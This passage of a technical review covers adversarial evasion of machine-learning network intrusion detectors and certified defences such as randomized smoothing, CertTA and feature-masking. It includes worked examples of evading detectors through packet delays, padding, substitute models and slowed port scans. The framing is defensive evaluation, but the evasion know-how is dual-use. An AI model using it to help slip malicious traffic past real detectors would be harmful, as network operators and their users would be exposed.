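| Random forest | 12.1% | 62.8% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 18.1% | 59.4% |
| KitNET, the anomaly detector in Kitsune | 2.6% | 69.7% |

The mixed substitute doesn't explain the whole gain, because ETA also chooses its features differently.

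Zhang and colleagues then limited the attacker's knowledge. With a tenth of the target's features, ETA succeeded on 35% to 66% of attempts, depending on the model. With all the features but only 1% of the training data, it succeeded on at least 90%. That 1% was a random sample of the target's own labelled data, which an outsider can rarely obtain, and the substitute had the same design as the target. The result therefore does not establish their conclusion that the attack works even when the target's dataset is unavailable. It does change the objection to Adv-Bot, because half of the training data may be far more than a substitute needs. The main difficulty is then getting data that resembles the target network's.

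ETA's designers also recorded traffic on a laboratory network of 12 servers and gave the attacker 10% of the data and half of the features. Detection rates fell from 92% to 12% for botnet traffic, from 95% to 5% for password guessing, from 97% to 13% for port scans and from 98% to 16% for floods. But ETA edits features, and its designers leave generating real traffic to other research. They also concede that their constraints are hard to translate into traffic for the packet features that Kitsune uses, on which the Mirai results above are based. The experiments are good evidence that keeping the model secret offers limited protection, but much weaker evidence that anyone could send the evading traffic.

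### Evidence about what attackers do

The best-known argument against worrying about such methods is that criminals don't need them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector had classified with low confidence, some 9,000 in July 2022 alone. Most were unlike the training data. Among the rest, they found old tricks such as blurring, cropping and misspelling. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) also describes these findings.

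A weakness in a model may not be exploitable in the system that uses it. According to a published description, Facebook's spam filter has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and the first layers block large-scale probing. The filter's response is delayed and reflects several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell what the model decided.

This evidence is useful for phishing and spam, but it doesn't cover network traffic. The phishing sample also contains only pages on which the detector was unsure, so it would miss any evasion that made the detector confident a page was harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to intrusion detectors, because outsiders can see neither the detectors' gradients nor their answers. It considers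 blind changes the most practical attack.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could also run much the same search without gradients, by trying random changes and keeping the best. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* reviews documented evasions of deployed systems and finds that they typically begin with a way to make unlimited queries. In one case, testers trained a substitute for the email-security company Proofpoint's detector and used it to design messages that got through. Substitutes can therefore work against commercial products, at least when attackers can see the product's answers. Published success rates may still be too high, since *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query-based attacks on image classifiers do worse against live cloud services than research papers suggest.

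The stronger part of the argument from practice concerns the time, effort and money an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that time matters more than queries. Yet of the 88 research papers they reviewed on attacking or defending machine-learning models, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. They also quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces many varied attacks.

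If AI agents can write and run attack variants with little human effort, an attacker could try more tools and settings than a person would have patience for. But the attacker still has to test those variants somewhere. Against a detector that sends silent alerts, the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt, which also warns the defender. Automation would help most when the attacker can practise on a good substitute for the detector or a purchased copy.

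### Why assume full knowledge

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* defends the opposite assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and attackers can't extract it by querying the system.

A detector's parameters are a poor secret by this standard. Daily retraining replaces them, but the new model resembles the old one so closely that attacks using outdated gradients still got 10% to 14% of malicious records past the neural network. ETA shows that an attacker with similar data may not need the parameters. Feature lists are hardly safer, since detector designers often publish them. Employees can also leave and take their knowledge with them, and an attacker can buy a commercial product and study it.

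Assuming a fully informed attacker also reduces the number of tests needed, because one strong test can replace many weaker ones. Such an attacker can always ignore what they know, so, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* states, robustness to fully informed attackers implies robustness to less informed ones.

That implication holds only for the best possible attack and for a fixed set of actions. A gradient search can fail where a better attack succeeds, as Simonetto and colleagues showed with a genetic search on the botnet data. A fully informed attacker who may only change each feature by up to 10% cannot switch to opening a new connection for every password, even though that works better.

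Evidence about attacks in practice therefore supports testing simple changes first, but it is a poor reason to rely on secrecy. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. A company can reasonably buy such a defence if the evaluation states what an attacker would need to know to defeat it. For the retrained neural network, an attacker would need a copy of the current model, though one from two days ago might be enough.

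## Certificates that cover a stated set of changes

An attack may fail only because its search was poor. A certificate removes that doubt by proving that no change within a stated set alters the model's answer, but the guarantee holds against a real attacker only if the set contains every change that attacker can make.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can certify almost any classifier, because it runs the model many times and never needs to examine its inner workings. Two groups had proposed it with looser guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest one possible. Given a classifier $f$ and a noise level $\sigma$, the method handles a record $x$ in four steps:

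1. Copy the record many times and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature of every copy.
2. Run $f$ on each copy and take the most common answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a cautious estimate $p$ of how often $f$ gives that answer on noisy copies. The calculation overstates the true rate with probability at most $\alpha$.
4. If $p$ is above one half, compute the radius $R$. Otherwise, abstain.

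The radius is

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. In practice, a small first batch of copies picks the answer and a larger second batch estimates $p$.

Together these steps make a "smoothed" classifier. The certificate applies to this classifier, not to $f$, and guarantees that it gives the same answer for every record within a straight-line distance $R$ of $x$.

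Suppose that $\sigma = 0.25$, $\alpha = 0.001$ and all 200 copies in the second batch get the answer "malicious". If the true rate were $q$, a unanimous vote would have probability $q^{200}$. The cautious estimate is the rate at which that probability equals 0.001:

$$p = 0.001^{1/200} \approx 0.966, \qquad R \approx 0.25 \times 1.826 \approx 0.46.$$

No vote of 200 copies can give a larger radius at this noise level. If only 190 agree, $p$ falls to about 0.88 and $R$ to about 0.30. If fewer than 123 agree, the method abstains. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies would raise $R$ to about 0.62.

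The proof treats an attack as a shift $\delta$ of the whole cloud of noisy copies. Many different base classifiers could have produced the same vote, so Cohen and colleagues look for the one that the shift would hurt most. It turns out to have a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. For this classifier, the share of "malicious" votes falls from $p$ to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

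which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < R$. In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the share from 96.6% to 73% at worst, so the majority answer survives.

The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it also works for decision trees. But Cohen and colleagues proved that the votes alone can't certify any larger region. With equal Gaussian noise on every feature, the region is always a ball, which rarely matches the shape of the changes a network attacker can make.

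More noise gives larger radii but makes records harder to recognise. Certified accuracy reflects both effects. It is the share of test records that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least a chosen radius. Apart from the small chance of error in step 3, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy over the ball of that radius. A heuristic attack gives an upper bound, so reporting both bounds shows how much uncertainty about robust accuracy remains.

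### Noise on the features an attacker controls

Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, certified detectors built from two language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which receive each flow record as text. Li sorts the features into three groups:

- **Directly controllable** features are those the attacker can set precisely, such as the destination port, TCP flags and the number of packets they send.
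- **Indirectly controllable** features emerge from sustained behaviour, such as the average gap between packets in both directions.
- **Uncontrollable** features depend on the other machine or the network, such as the number of bytes a server returns.

Li adds noise only to the first group, which contains 14 of 25 features in CIC-IDS-2018 (called CICIDS18 in earlier experiments), 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022. The theorem then covers any change shorter than $R$ that affects only features in that group.

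The models also had to learn to cope with noise. By default, Li fine-tuned them on one clean and two noisy copies of each training record. Certification used the same numbers as the worked example, with 40 test records per class for all but one small class. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05:

| Dataset | Model | Clean training, noise on controllable features | Noise on controllable features in training and testing | Controllable features in training, all features in testing | Noise on all features in training and testing |
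|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | LLaMA3 | 20.6% | 76% | 4% | 57% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3 | 14.4% | 68% | 22% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021 | LLaMA3 | 33.3% | 82% | 33% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3 | 56.7% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022 | LLaMA3 | – | 4% | 5% | 67% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3 | – | 10% | 9% | 60% |

A radius of 0.05 limits the combined change to all the features, so it does not cover a change of 0.05 to every feature at once. If each of $k$ features may move by $\varepsilon$, the furthest permitted record is $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$ from the original. Covering changes of 0.05 to each of the 14 features in CIC-IDS-2018 therefore takes a radius of 0.187. At that radius, certified accuracy was 69.4% for LLaMA3 and 55.0% for Qwen3. HIKARI-2021 needs a radius of 0.25, at which certified accuracy was 65.0% for LLaMA3 and 100% for Qwen3. Li's headline range of 55–100% comes from these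 four results.

Certified accuracy counts a record as a failure if its label could change from one attack to another, even though the detector would still raise an alert. It may therefore understate the detector's robustness to evasion.

A certificate also measures how stable a model's predictions are, which is different from how accurate they are. When Li ran LLaMA3 on a dataset it hadn't trained on, the model never abstained, but its certified accuracy on three balanced classes was only 33.3%, the same score a model would get by giving every record the same answer.

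### Matching the noise in training and testing

The most striking difference was for LLaMA3 on CIC-IDS-2018. Adding noise only to the controllable features, instead of to all features, cut abstentions from 68% to 8% of records and raised certified accuracy from 4% to 76%. Li first attributes the gain to leaving out features that the attacker can't change, but the model was also trained with noise only on the controllable features, so the test with noise on all features didn't match its training.

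Li checked this by training separate models with noise on every feature. Certified accuracy under that noise then rose from 4% to 57%, closing 53 points of the 72-point gap. On HIKARI-2021, the LLaMA3 model trained this way did better than the specialised one, with 99% against 82%. Its certificate also covers changes of the same total length to all 82 features, so an evaluator would have no reason to prefer the narrower certificate on that dataset.

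Another control took the models trained with noise on every feature and certified them on a subset of features. Across the six combinations of dataset and model, mean certified accuracy was 70.0% with noise on the controllable features and 72.0% with noise on random subsets of the same size. Individual results ranged from a 13-point lead for the controllable features to a 20-point lead for the random ones. The averages give no sign that controllable features are generally easier to certify. In an earlier test, random subsets trailed by as much as 55 points, but those models had been trained with noise on the controllable features only.

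So most of the improvement comes from matching the noise in training to the noise in testing. Choosing the controllable features is still sensible because a certificate for randomly chosen features would cover changes the attacker can't make and omit some that they can.

The method failed under the default recipe on RT-IoT2022, a dataset of traffic from connected devices. The smoothed LLaMA3 model abstained on 78% of records, and its top answer was correct for 36%. The same model reached 70% certified accuracy when the noise was applied to a random subset of features instead, so it was least stable on the features that the attacker controls. Training on four noisy copies per record instead of two raised certified accuracy from 4% to 76% for LLaMA3 and from 10% to 69% for Qwen3. The same change lowered LLaMA3's result on CIC-IDS-2018 from 76% to 61%. The number of copies therefore needs tuning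 for each dataset, on records that the evaluator won't use for the final result.

Comparable results don't always require a language model. Trained without noise, XGBoost, which uses gradient-boosted trees, reached 74% on RT-IoT2022, close to the best language-model result. It also takes far less computation to run. Li rules out real-time use of the certified language models because each record takes 200 runs.

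### A flag is further away than the radius

The radius means little until the evaluator converts it into changes to traffic. Li describes the feature scaling both as division by the standard deviation and as conversion to a range from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.46 lets a single feature move by less than half a standard deviation under the first description, and by almost half its range under the second.

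With $\sigma = 0.25$, no certificate in either version can cover a single switched TCP flag, even though Li lists flags among the features that the attacker can set precisely. A flag is a yes-or-no feature, so switching it is a change of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. After division by the standard deviation, the change is at least 2, because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no feature is never above 0.5.

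An attacker who stays within the radius can't switch a flag, so Li calls the certificate conservative for flags. A real attacker can go outside the radius, though. Raising $\sigma$ to 1 lifts the maximum radius to 1.83. With that setting, LLaMA3's median radius on CIC-IDS-2018 was 0.958 among the records it didn't abstain on, still just short of the distance needed to switch one flag on the more favourable scale.

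Li also tried attacks designed against a different model. At most 8.6% succeeded against the smoothed detectors, while certified accuracy in the same comparison ranged from 59.4% to 81.7%. The true robustness doesn't necessarily lie between these figures, because the attacks limited the change to each feature while the certificate limited the total distance. The attack results also exclude records that the detector already mislabelled.

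### What a one-second pause does to the certificate

The certificate leaves a larger gap in coverage by holding the indirectly controllable features fixed. Li excludes them because the attacker can't set them precisely, but changing them imprecisely may be enough for evasion. The following calculation is an inference from Li's definitions, not a result in the paper.

Consider the average gap between packets in a flow, which Li classes as indirectly controllable in CIC-IDS-2018 because it depends on both sides' timing. A flow of 11 packets has ten gaps of 0.2 seconds each. The attacker waits one extra second before sending one of their packets, and everything else proceeds as before:

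| Feature | Li's group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packets and bytes sent | Direct | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Port, protocol and flags | Direct | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Average gap | Indirect | 0.2 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Standard deviation of the gaps | Indirect | 0 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

An attacker who can only delay packets, one of the most limited in these experiments, falls outside the certified set. The delay changes none of the 14 features with noise, but it does change others, and the theorem requires those to stay the same. A larger radius wouldn't help, because the change already has length zero in the features that the radius covers.

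Padding has a similar effect. If the attacker adds 1,200 bytes to a flow that carried 6,000 bytes in 2 seconds, the directly controllable byte count rises, but so does the flow's rate, from 3,000 to 3,600 bytes per second. Li places flow rates in the indirect group. Such side-effect features break the containment condition for a bound on the real attacker. The problem is somewhat smaller for HIKARI-2021 and RT-IoT2022, where Li counts the gaps between the attacker's own packets as directly controllable, but any flow-wide timing features in those datasets would still change.

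Li acknowledges that the features depend on one another, but argues that the certificate remains valid because independent noise covers every feasible change and more. This argument holds only for feasible changes that leave the indirect features unchanged.

A cheap partial repair was already within reach. In a further test, Li kept $\sigma$ at 0.25 for the controllable features and added a little noise, with $\sigma = 0.05$, to all the others. Certified accuracy changed by at most 2 points. Li kept the narrower certificate, but rescaling each feature by its own noise level $\sigma_i$ turns the standard theorem into one that covers every change with

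$$\sum_i \left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2 < \Phi^{-1}(p)^2.$$

With a unanimous vote of 200 copies, this would allow one indirect feature to move by about 0.09 if nothing else changed. That may be too little to cover the pause, but in Li's test it would have caused almost no loss of accuracy.

### Earlier certificates with a radius for each feature

Earlier certificates for traffic had already used different noise for different features. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *BARS* to giving every feature the same radius, because packet counts and durations have different meanings and distributions. Their method learns to reshape the noise so that it extends towards the model's decision boundary. It then reports a radius $r_i$ for each feature and the average of these radii as a summary.

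They tested it on Kitsune, on CADE, which looks for new kinds of traffic, and on ACID, which classifies malicious traffic. Its guarantees were tighter than the baseline methods' for all three. It was also about 99% faster on average than complete certification, which checks a neural network exactly.

BARS fits the shape of the certified region to the model's boundary, but an evaluator needs a region that reflects what the attacker can change. Suppose a detector has two features, and its certificate allows changes of 0.1 to packet size and 1.9 to the server's response time, for an average radius of 1.0. A second detector's certificate allows 0.8 for each, for an average of 0.8. If an attacker can change only packet sizes, the second detector has the better guarantee despite its lower average. Reporting each feature's radius and marking which features the attacker can influence would be more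 informative.

### Padding, delay and inserted packets in one proof

Another way to deal with side effects is to add noise to the packets and then recompute the features. The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so the software that computes the features can count as part of the classifier. A guarantee about changes to packets then accounts for their effects on every feature, including the average gap.

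Gaussian noise doesn't suit attacks that insert packets, because a packet is either present or absent, whereas packet sizes and delays can change by small amounts. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) develops a certificate that covers padding, delays and dummy packets together. The method creates noisy copies of a flow, using noise that accounts for both small changes and insertions, and derives a robust region from the votes on those copies.

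It wouldn't be enough to certify delays and insertions separately. In an invented example, a detector uses one timing value and a list of packets. The noise adds Gaussian noise to the timing value and deletes each packet with a probability of 80%. On noisy copies of the original flow, 90% of the votes are "malicious". The worst cases are:

| Attack | Lowest possible share of "malicious" votes |
|---|---|
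| A delay of 1.2 noise standard deviations | 53% |
| One inserted packet | 72% |
| Both | 43% |

The delay result comes from the same formula as before. For the insertion, 80% of the copies lose the new packet and look like copies of the original flow, so the original answer keeps at least 0.8 × 90% = 72% of the votes. With both changes, the copies without the new packet still have the delay, so only 0.8 × 53% ≈ 43% of the votes are guaranteed, and the combination could change the majority answer even though neither change can do so alone.

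Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, prove the general point. The worst-case classifier ranks each noisy copy by how much likelier it would be after the attack than before. If the noise on the two parts is independent, this ratio is the product of one ratio for the discrete part and one for the continuous part:

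$$\gamma(z_1,z_2) = \gamma_1(z_1)\,\gamma_2(z_2).$$

The worst case uses a single threshold on the product, which separate thresholds on the two factors generally can't reproduce. Delattre and colleagues derive an exact joint certificate for this setting. They tested it on tables of mixed features and on safety filters for combined text and images, but not on network traffic. They call CertTA's method "ad hoc", which criticizes its generality but doesn't identify an error in its guarantee.

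Yan and colleagues evaluated CertTA on two datasets with six traffic classifiers, some using flow statistics and others using packet sequences or raw bytes. They report that CertTA gave much stronger guarantees than three earlier methods, including BARS, against attacks that included Amoeba, with very little loss of performance on unaltered traffic.

The results can't be used to rank CertTA against Li's method because the two certify different sets of changes. CertTA has a clear advantage in coverage, though, because it was designed for delays, which Li's certificate for CIC-IDS-2018 omits, and for dummy packets, which change many features at once.

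Yan and colleagues also combined CertTA with anomaly detectors such as Kitsune. An attacker who makes small changes stays within the certified region and can't alter the classifier's answer. Larger changes may escape the region, but they also make the traffic stranger and more likely to trigger the anomaly detector. In their experiments, the combination stopped a consistently high share of attacks, whether the changes were small or large. The proof covers only changes within the certified region, however, and an attacker could escape that region without triggering the anomaly detector by switching to a tool whose traffic looks ordinary.

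### Specifications and counterexamples

Smoothing certifies one record at a time, while a formal verifier can prove that a model satisfies a written rule, called a specification, for every record the rule covers. For the two invented detectors from earlier, a specification might require the answer "malicious" for every flow with a mean packet size of 600 to 1,500 bytes and a duration of 2 to 60 seconds. The verifier either proves that the model satisfies the specification or finds a counterexample. For detector B, which flags only flows shorter than 5 seconds, one counterexample is a flow of 600-byte packets that lasts 6 seconds.

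This has two advantages over smoothing. The evaluator can choose a region that matches the attacker's abilities, such as one that permits larger packets but not smaller ones. The proof also applies to the original detector, with no added noise and no chance of a sampling error. But it requires a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the intermediate values that a network computes.

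*Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, argues for small, simple intrusion detectors trained on carefully designed synthetic traffic. Flood writes knowledge about networks as specifications, uses adversarial training to make a model satisfy them, and then verifies whether it does. Accuracy on datasets the model hadn't trained on improved by more than 35%. Flood also compares the approach with BARS and finds that certification fails in settings likely to occur in practice.

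The gain on other datasets matters because most certificates cover only a small region around a known record. When Verkerken and colleagues changed one option in a password-guessing tool, flow duration rose by more than 400%, far beyond any radius in Li's experiments. A specification can cover a change that large, but only if its author thinks to include it.

When a proof fails, Flood turns the verifier's counterexamples into attacks that obey network constraints and correspond to traffic someone could send. In some cases, these improved on standard attacks. Unlike the solver in PANTS, the verifier searches the model itself, so it can prove that a region contains no evasion.

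If an evaluator can turn a counterexample into working traffic, the detector has a real weakness. If not, the specification may be too broad, and the evaluator can exclude that record and run the verifier again. Each exclusion needs a reason based on what the attacker can do, because the new proof doesn't cover the excluded traffic. Failing to find a matching packet sequence isn't enough, because the search may have missed one.

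## How to specify what the attacker may do

A verifier can check a detector against any specified region of traffic, but a person still has to decide which region a real attacker could reach. That decision must cover the four kinds of constraint described by Pierazzi and colleagues, and Li's three groups of features settle part of it for one certificate. Other published procedures start from either the attacker's position or the features.

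### Five kinds of power over the detector

Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attacker by their "power" over five elements of the target. They assume an intruder who already controls at least one machine on the network, and they judge how plausible each form of power is:

| Element | Possible values | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No access, read, write | Unlikely; for a bought detector, the attacker would have to break into the vendor |
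| Feature set | No, partial or full knowledge | Partial knowledge is realistic because detectors use similar features |
| Trained model | No, partial or full knowledge | Any knowledge is unlikely |
| Feedback ("oracle") | None, limited, unlimited | Limited if the detector blocks traffic; unlimited only with a bought copy or a compromised detector |
| Manipulation depth | Traffic or features | Traffic; editing features requires control of the software that computes them |

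The most realistic attacker in this model changes real traffic, knows some of the features, gets no feedback and can't touch the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues classified attacks published up to March 2021. Their table has 39 entries, 35 on evasion and four on poisoning, which corrupts the training data. Only five entries involve changing traffic, and only one, by Aiken and Scott-Hayward, fits the whole profile. Their changes to packet contents cut detection from 99.9% to 70%. Han and colleagues' attack may also fit, because their attacker never sees the detector's output, but the table lists it as needing hundreds of queries.

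The entries also suggest that researchers who gave the attacker extensive knowledge often paid too little attention to what the attacker could actually do. In 17 entries, the attacker fully knows both the features and the model, and more than three quarters of those did not check that the altered samples stayed valid and malicious. Only eight of the other 22 omitted that check. Reducing the attacker's knowledge in the unchecked entries would make their threat models look more realistic, but it would not make the altered traffic any more feasible.

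The model gives little help in choosing an action set. Four of its elements describe knowledge or access, and the fifth has only two values, so an attacker who can only delay packets falls in the same class as one who can rewrite the malware. Apruzzese and colleagues also require an altered sample to differ only slightly from the original. They concede that a completely new malware variant could evade a detector, but consider this contrary to the purpose of adversarial attacks. Their rule would exclude the change from shared to separate connections that Verkerken and colleagues, including Apruzzese, later tested.

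### An insider in a power grid

In *Penetrating the Power Grid*, Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek applied the five elements to a smart grid, an electricity network that computers monitor and control. Their attacker is an insider with physical and administrative access to the grid's network. The insider knows the detector's features and can record traffic to train a substitute detector, but doesn't know how the detector's algorithm is configured and doesn't query the detector. These assumptions follow from the insider's position, so readers can judge them more easily than a bare "grey-box" label.

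The data came from a testbed with four devices that open circuit breakers. Each record has 128 features, of which 116 are electrical measurements such as voltage and current and 12 come from logs. Mutua and colleagues gave half the data to the defender and half to the attacker. The attacker altered records with the one-step gradient attack FGSM and with JSMA, which selects influential features to change. The detectors' accuracy fell as follows:

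| Detector | Unaltered | FGSM, step 0.001 | FGSM, step 0.45 | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.7% | 82.7% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| XGBoost | 94.6% | 92.4% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 55.3% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

The careful description of the insider had little effect on the attack. Mutua and colleagues say their approach respects the constraints of the domain, but they don't describe a step that enforces them or list the features the insider can change. FGSM can change a voltage, a current and a log entry at once. Many of the measurements are physically linked, so an insider who can trip a breaker can't freely choose the resulting voltages. An administrator might be able to falsify the readings a device reports, which would make direct edits more realistic, but the threat model would then have to name the devices and specify how the logs stay consistent with the falsified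 readings.

In *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*, Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues instead started from the traffic to attack detectors that monitor Modbus TCP, a protocol for controlling industrial equipment.

### Scoring each feature

elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, start from the features. They rate how easily an attacker could change each one through real traffic while the attack still works. The score combines five factors:

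| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| $s_1$: role in the connection | 0 for protocols, addresses, ports and connection states; otherwise 1 |
| $s_2$: number of possible values | 0 for one value, 0.5 for two, rising to 1 at 255 |
| $s_3$: number $c$ of correlated features | $0.5 + 0.5/2^c$ |
| $s_4$: access | 1 for the attacker's own packets; for replies and counts across connections, 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on how they correlate with those packets |
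| $s_5$: dependence on the whole flow | 0.5 for means and standard deviations; otherwise 1 |

The score is their geometric mean:

$$PS = (s_1 s_2 s_3 s_4 s_5)^{1/5}.$$

A feature has low perturb-ability if its score is 0 and high perturb-ability if its score is at least 0.87. The 0.87 threshold is the fifth root of one half, so a feature still rates as high if one factor is 0.5 and the others are 1.

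If the longest gap between the attacker's packets has many possible values and three correlated features, its factors are 1, 1, 0.5625, 1 and 1, which give a score of 0.89. The average gap, with the same correlations, gets 0.5 for the last factor and a score of 0.78, which is medium. elShehaby and Matrawy reason that changing an average means changing the whole flow. But a single long pause raises both the longest gap and the average, so the average is barely harder to change.

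Zeros affect the ratings more than these differences do. The score can't fall below about 0.57 unless a factor is 0, so a feature is rated low exactly when at least one of its factors is 0. elShehaby and Matrawy rated 25 of the 47 features in UNSW-NB15 low and 18 high. In a corrected version of CICIDS18, they rated 38 of 88 low and 31 high.

### Dropping or masking the features that attackers can change

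The simplest defence trains the detector only on low-rated features. The second masks the other features, replacing each with a fixed typical value during both training and use. The third masks them only during use, so an operator can apply it to an existing detector without retraining.

Dropping features barely reduced accuracy on ordinary traffic. The neural network's accuracy went from 98.83% to 98.79% on UNSW-NB15 and stayed near 100% on CICIDS18. Some of the remaining features, such as the region of the destination address, may reveal more about the dataset than about attacks. However, detectors trained on low-rated features still performed well in a further test on malware traffic, which left out addresses.

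elShehaby and Matrawy used the junk-byte attack of Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi on that malware traffic. Without defences, it succeeded on 22.5% of TCP attempts and 39.4% of UDP attempts against a support vector machine, and on 38.4% of UDP attempts against a convolutional network. It never succeeded against the other two detectors. With any of the three defences, it never succeeded against any of the four detectors.

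That zero is unsurprising because padding changes only features that the defended detector ignores, so the detector receives the same information and gives the same answer with or without the attack. The test supports the ratings for padding but doesn't cover an attacker who slows a scan or switches tools.

An attack's success rate can also mislead when masking is applied only during use. The support vector machine's detection rate on unaltered malware fell from 99.7% to 30.6%, yet the measured evasion rate was still zero. This is because an attack counts as successful only if the detector had classified the original correctly. Adjustments such as a new alert threshold recovered much of the lost performance, raising the F1 score for malicious traffic from 0.44 to 0.82.

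elShehaby and Matrawy also tried two attacks that edit features under network rules. Masking during use cut their success rates on UNSW-NB15 from 19.8% and 59.7% to zero. Adversarial training left rates of 0.8% and 3.9%, and took over 40 minutes per attack to generate the examples. Masking is clearly cheaper, provided the ratings are right.

### When a rating is wrong

elShehaby and Matrawy assign the score to a feature, but what an attacker can change also depends on the attack. They give the destination address a zero because changing it would break the attack. That is true for an intruder who wants to scan one particular server, but a botnet operator can rent a server in another region, have the malware report there, and shape the server's replies.

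The score probably also misjudges counts across several connections, such as the UNSW-NB15 feature that gives the number of the last 100 connections that share a source and a destination. It treats such counts as beyond the attacker's control unless they correlate with features of the attacker's packets, but an attacker can change them by slowing a scan. Suppose other machines make ten connections per second while a scan makes 40. About 80 of the last 100 connections then belong to the scan. If the attacker slows down to one probe every two seconds, that number falls to about five.

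A detector that has lost its other features may depend heavily on this count, so the defence can make an incorrectly low rating more dangerous. elShehaby and Matrawy argue that their defence would probably leave attackers with fewer than five changeable features, but an attacker needs only one if that feature decides the label.

The opposite mistake is to remove a useful feature that the attacker couldn't have changed. The operator can notice this loss by testing on ordinary traffic, but a feature wrongly rated as hard to change causes no trouble until someone attacks it. When a rating is doubtful, it is therefore safer to treat the feature as changeable and measure how much worse the model performs without it.

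An evaluator can also check the ratings before training a model by carrying out each permitted action on a test network, recomputing the features and noting which ones change. If a low-rated feature changes and the attack still works, the rating is wrong for that attacker.

### A port scan written out in full

In this constructed example of a specification, an intruder has taken over an office laptop and wants to know which services a nearby server offers.

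| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Goal | Find out which of 1,000 chosen TCP ports on one server are open |
| Controlled hosts | The laptop only |
| Privileges | An ordinary user account |
| Tools and settings | Two scanning programs that need no special rights, with any port order, waiting time and number of simultaneous connections |
| Limit on delay | The scan must finish within 8 hours |
| Limit on volume | At most 3,000 connections, including repeated probes |
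| Knowledge | Everything about the model, as a safety margin |
| Queries | None, because the detector only alerts an analyst |
| Capture point | A switch beside the server that records all packets in both directions |
| Check of success | The scan's list of open ports matches the server's own list |
| Evasion | No record from the scan triggers an alert |

The goal limits how long the attacker can wait between probes. An attacker who probes 1,000 ports one at a time in eight hours has about 29 seconds per port. Waiting a minute each time would take almost 17 hours, so the evaluator excludes it. If the attacker needed to find only one open port, they could stop at the first and might be able to wait much longer between probes.

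The attacker's privileges rule out some changes that look harmless in a feature vector. Suppose 12 of the 1,000 ports are open. An attacker limited to an ordinary program can send data only after the server accepts a connection, so it can pad the traffic to those 12 ports but not to the 988 closed ones. A test that lets every record's byte count rise by 10% would allow changes this attacker can't make to nearly all the records.

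The evaluator could start with 16 scans, combining waits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 28 seconds with two port orders and both programs. If each scan probed one port at a time, all 16 would take about 43 hours. The worst result would be the exact worst case for those 16 variants, but a wait of 5 seconds or a different number of simultaneous connections might work better for the attacker. Full knowledge means the attacker may pick the variant that works best.

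The definition of evasion matters just as much. If a detector flagged each record with an independent probability of 1%, its detection rate would look negligible. But the chance of all 1,000 records in a scan getting past it would be $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. Records from one scan resemble each other, so the real chance could be much higher. The evaluator should report results for whole scans as well as single records.

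### Root access or a compromised router

With root access (full administrator rights), the attacker can send packets that ordinary programs can't. They can leave connections unfinished, choose unusual header values and pad the opening packets, including those sent to closed ports. The evaluator has to rerun the success check for each of these changes, because the server or a firewall may discard unusual packets. Root access on the laptop doesn't give the attacker direct control over the network path or the server's replies.

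A compromised router gives the attacker different abilities depending on its location. If it lies between the laptop and the capture point, it can delay or drop the laptop's packets before the switch records them, but the switch records the server's replies before they reach the router. If the capture point were on the laptop's side of the router, the router could alter the timing of the replies before they were recorded. The attacker could also scan from the router, which adds a second controlled host.

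Some routers also produce the flow records. An attacker who controls such a router could change the numbers in them directly, which would make a feature-space attack possible. The attacker could also delete the records, which would be simpler than fooling the model.

### Sets that are too narrow or too broad

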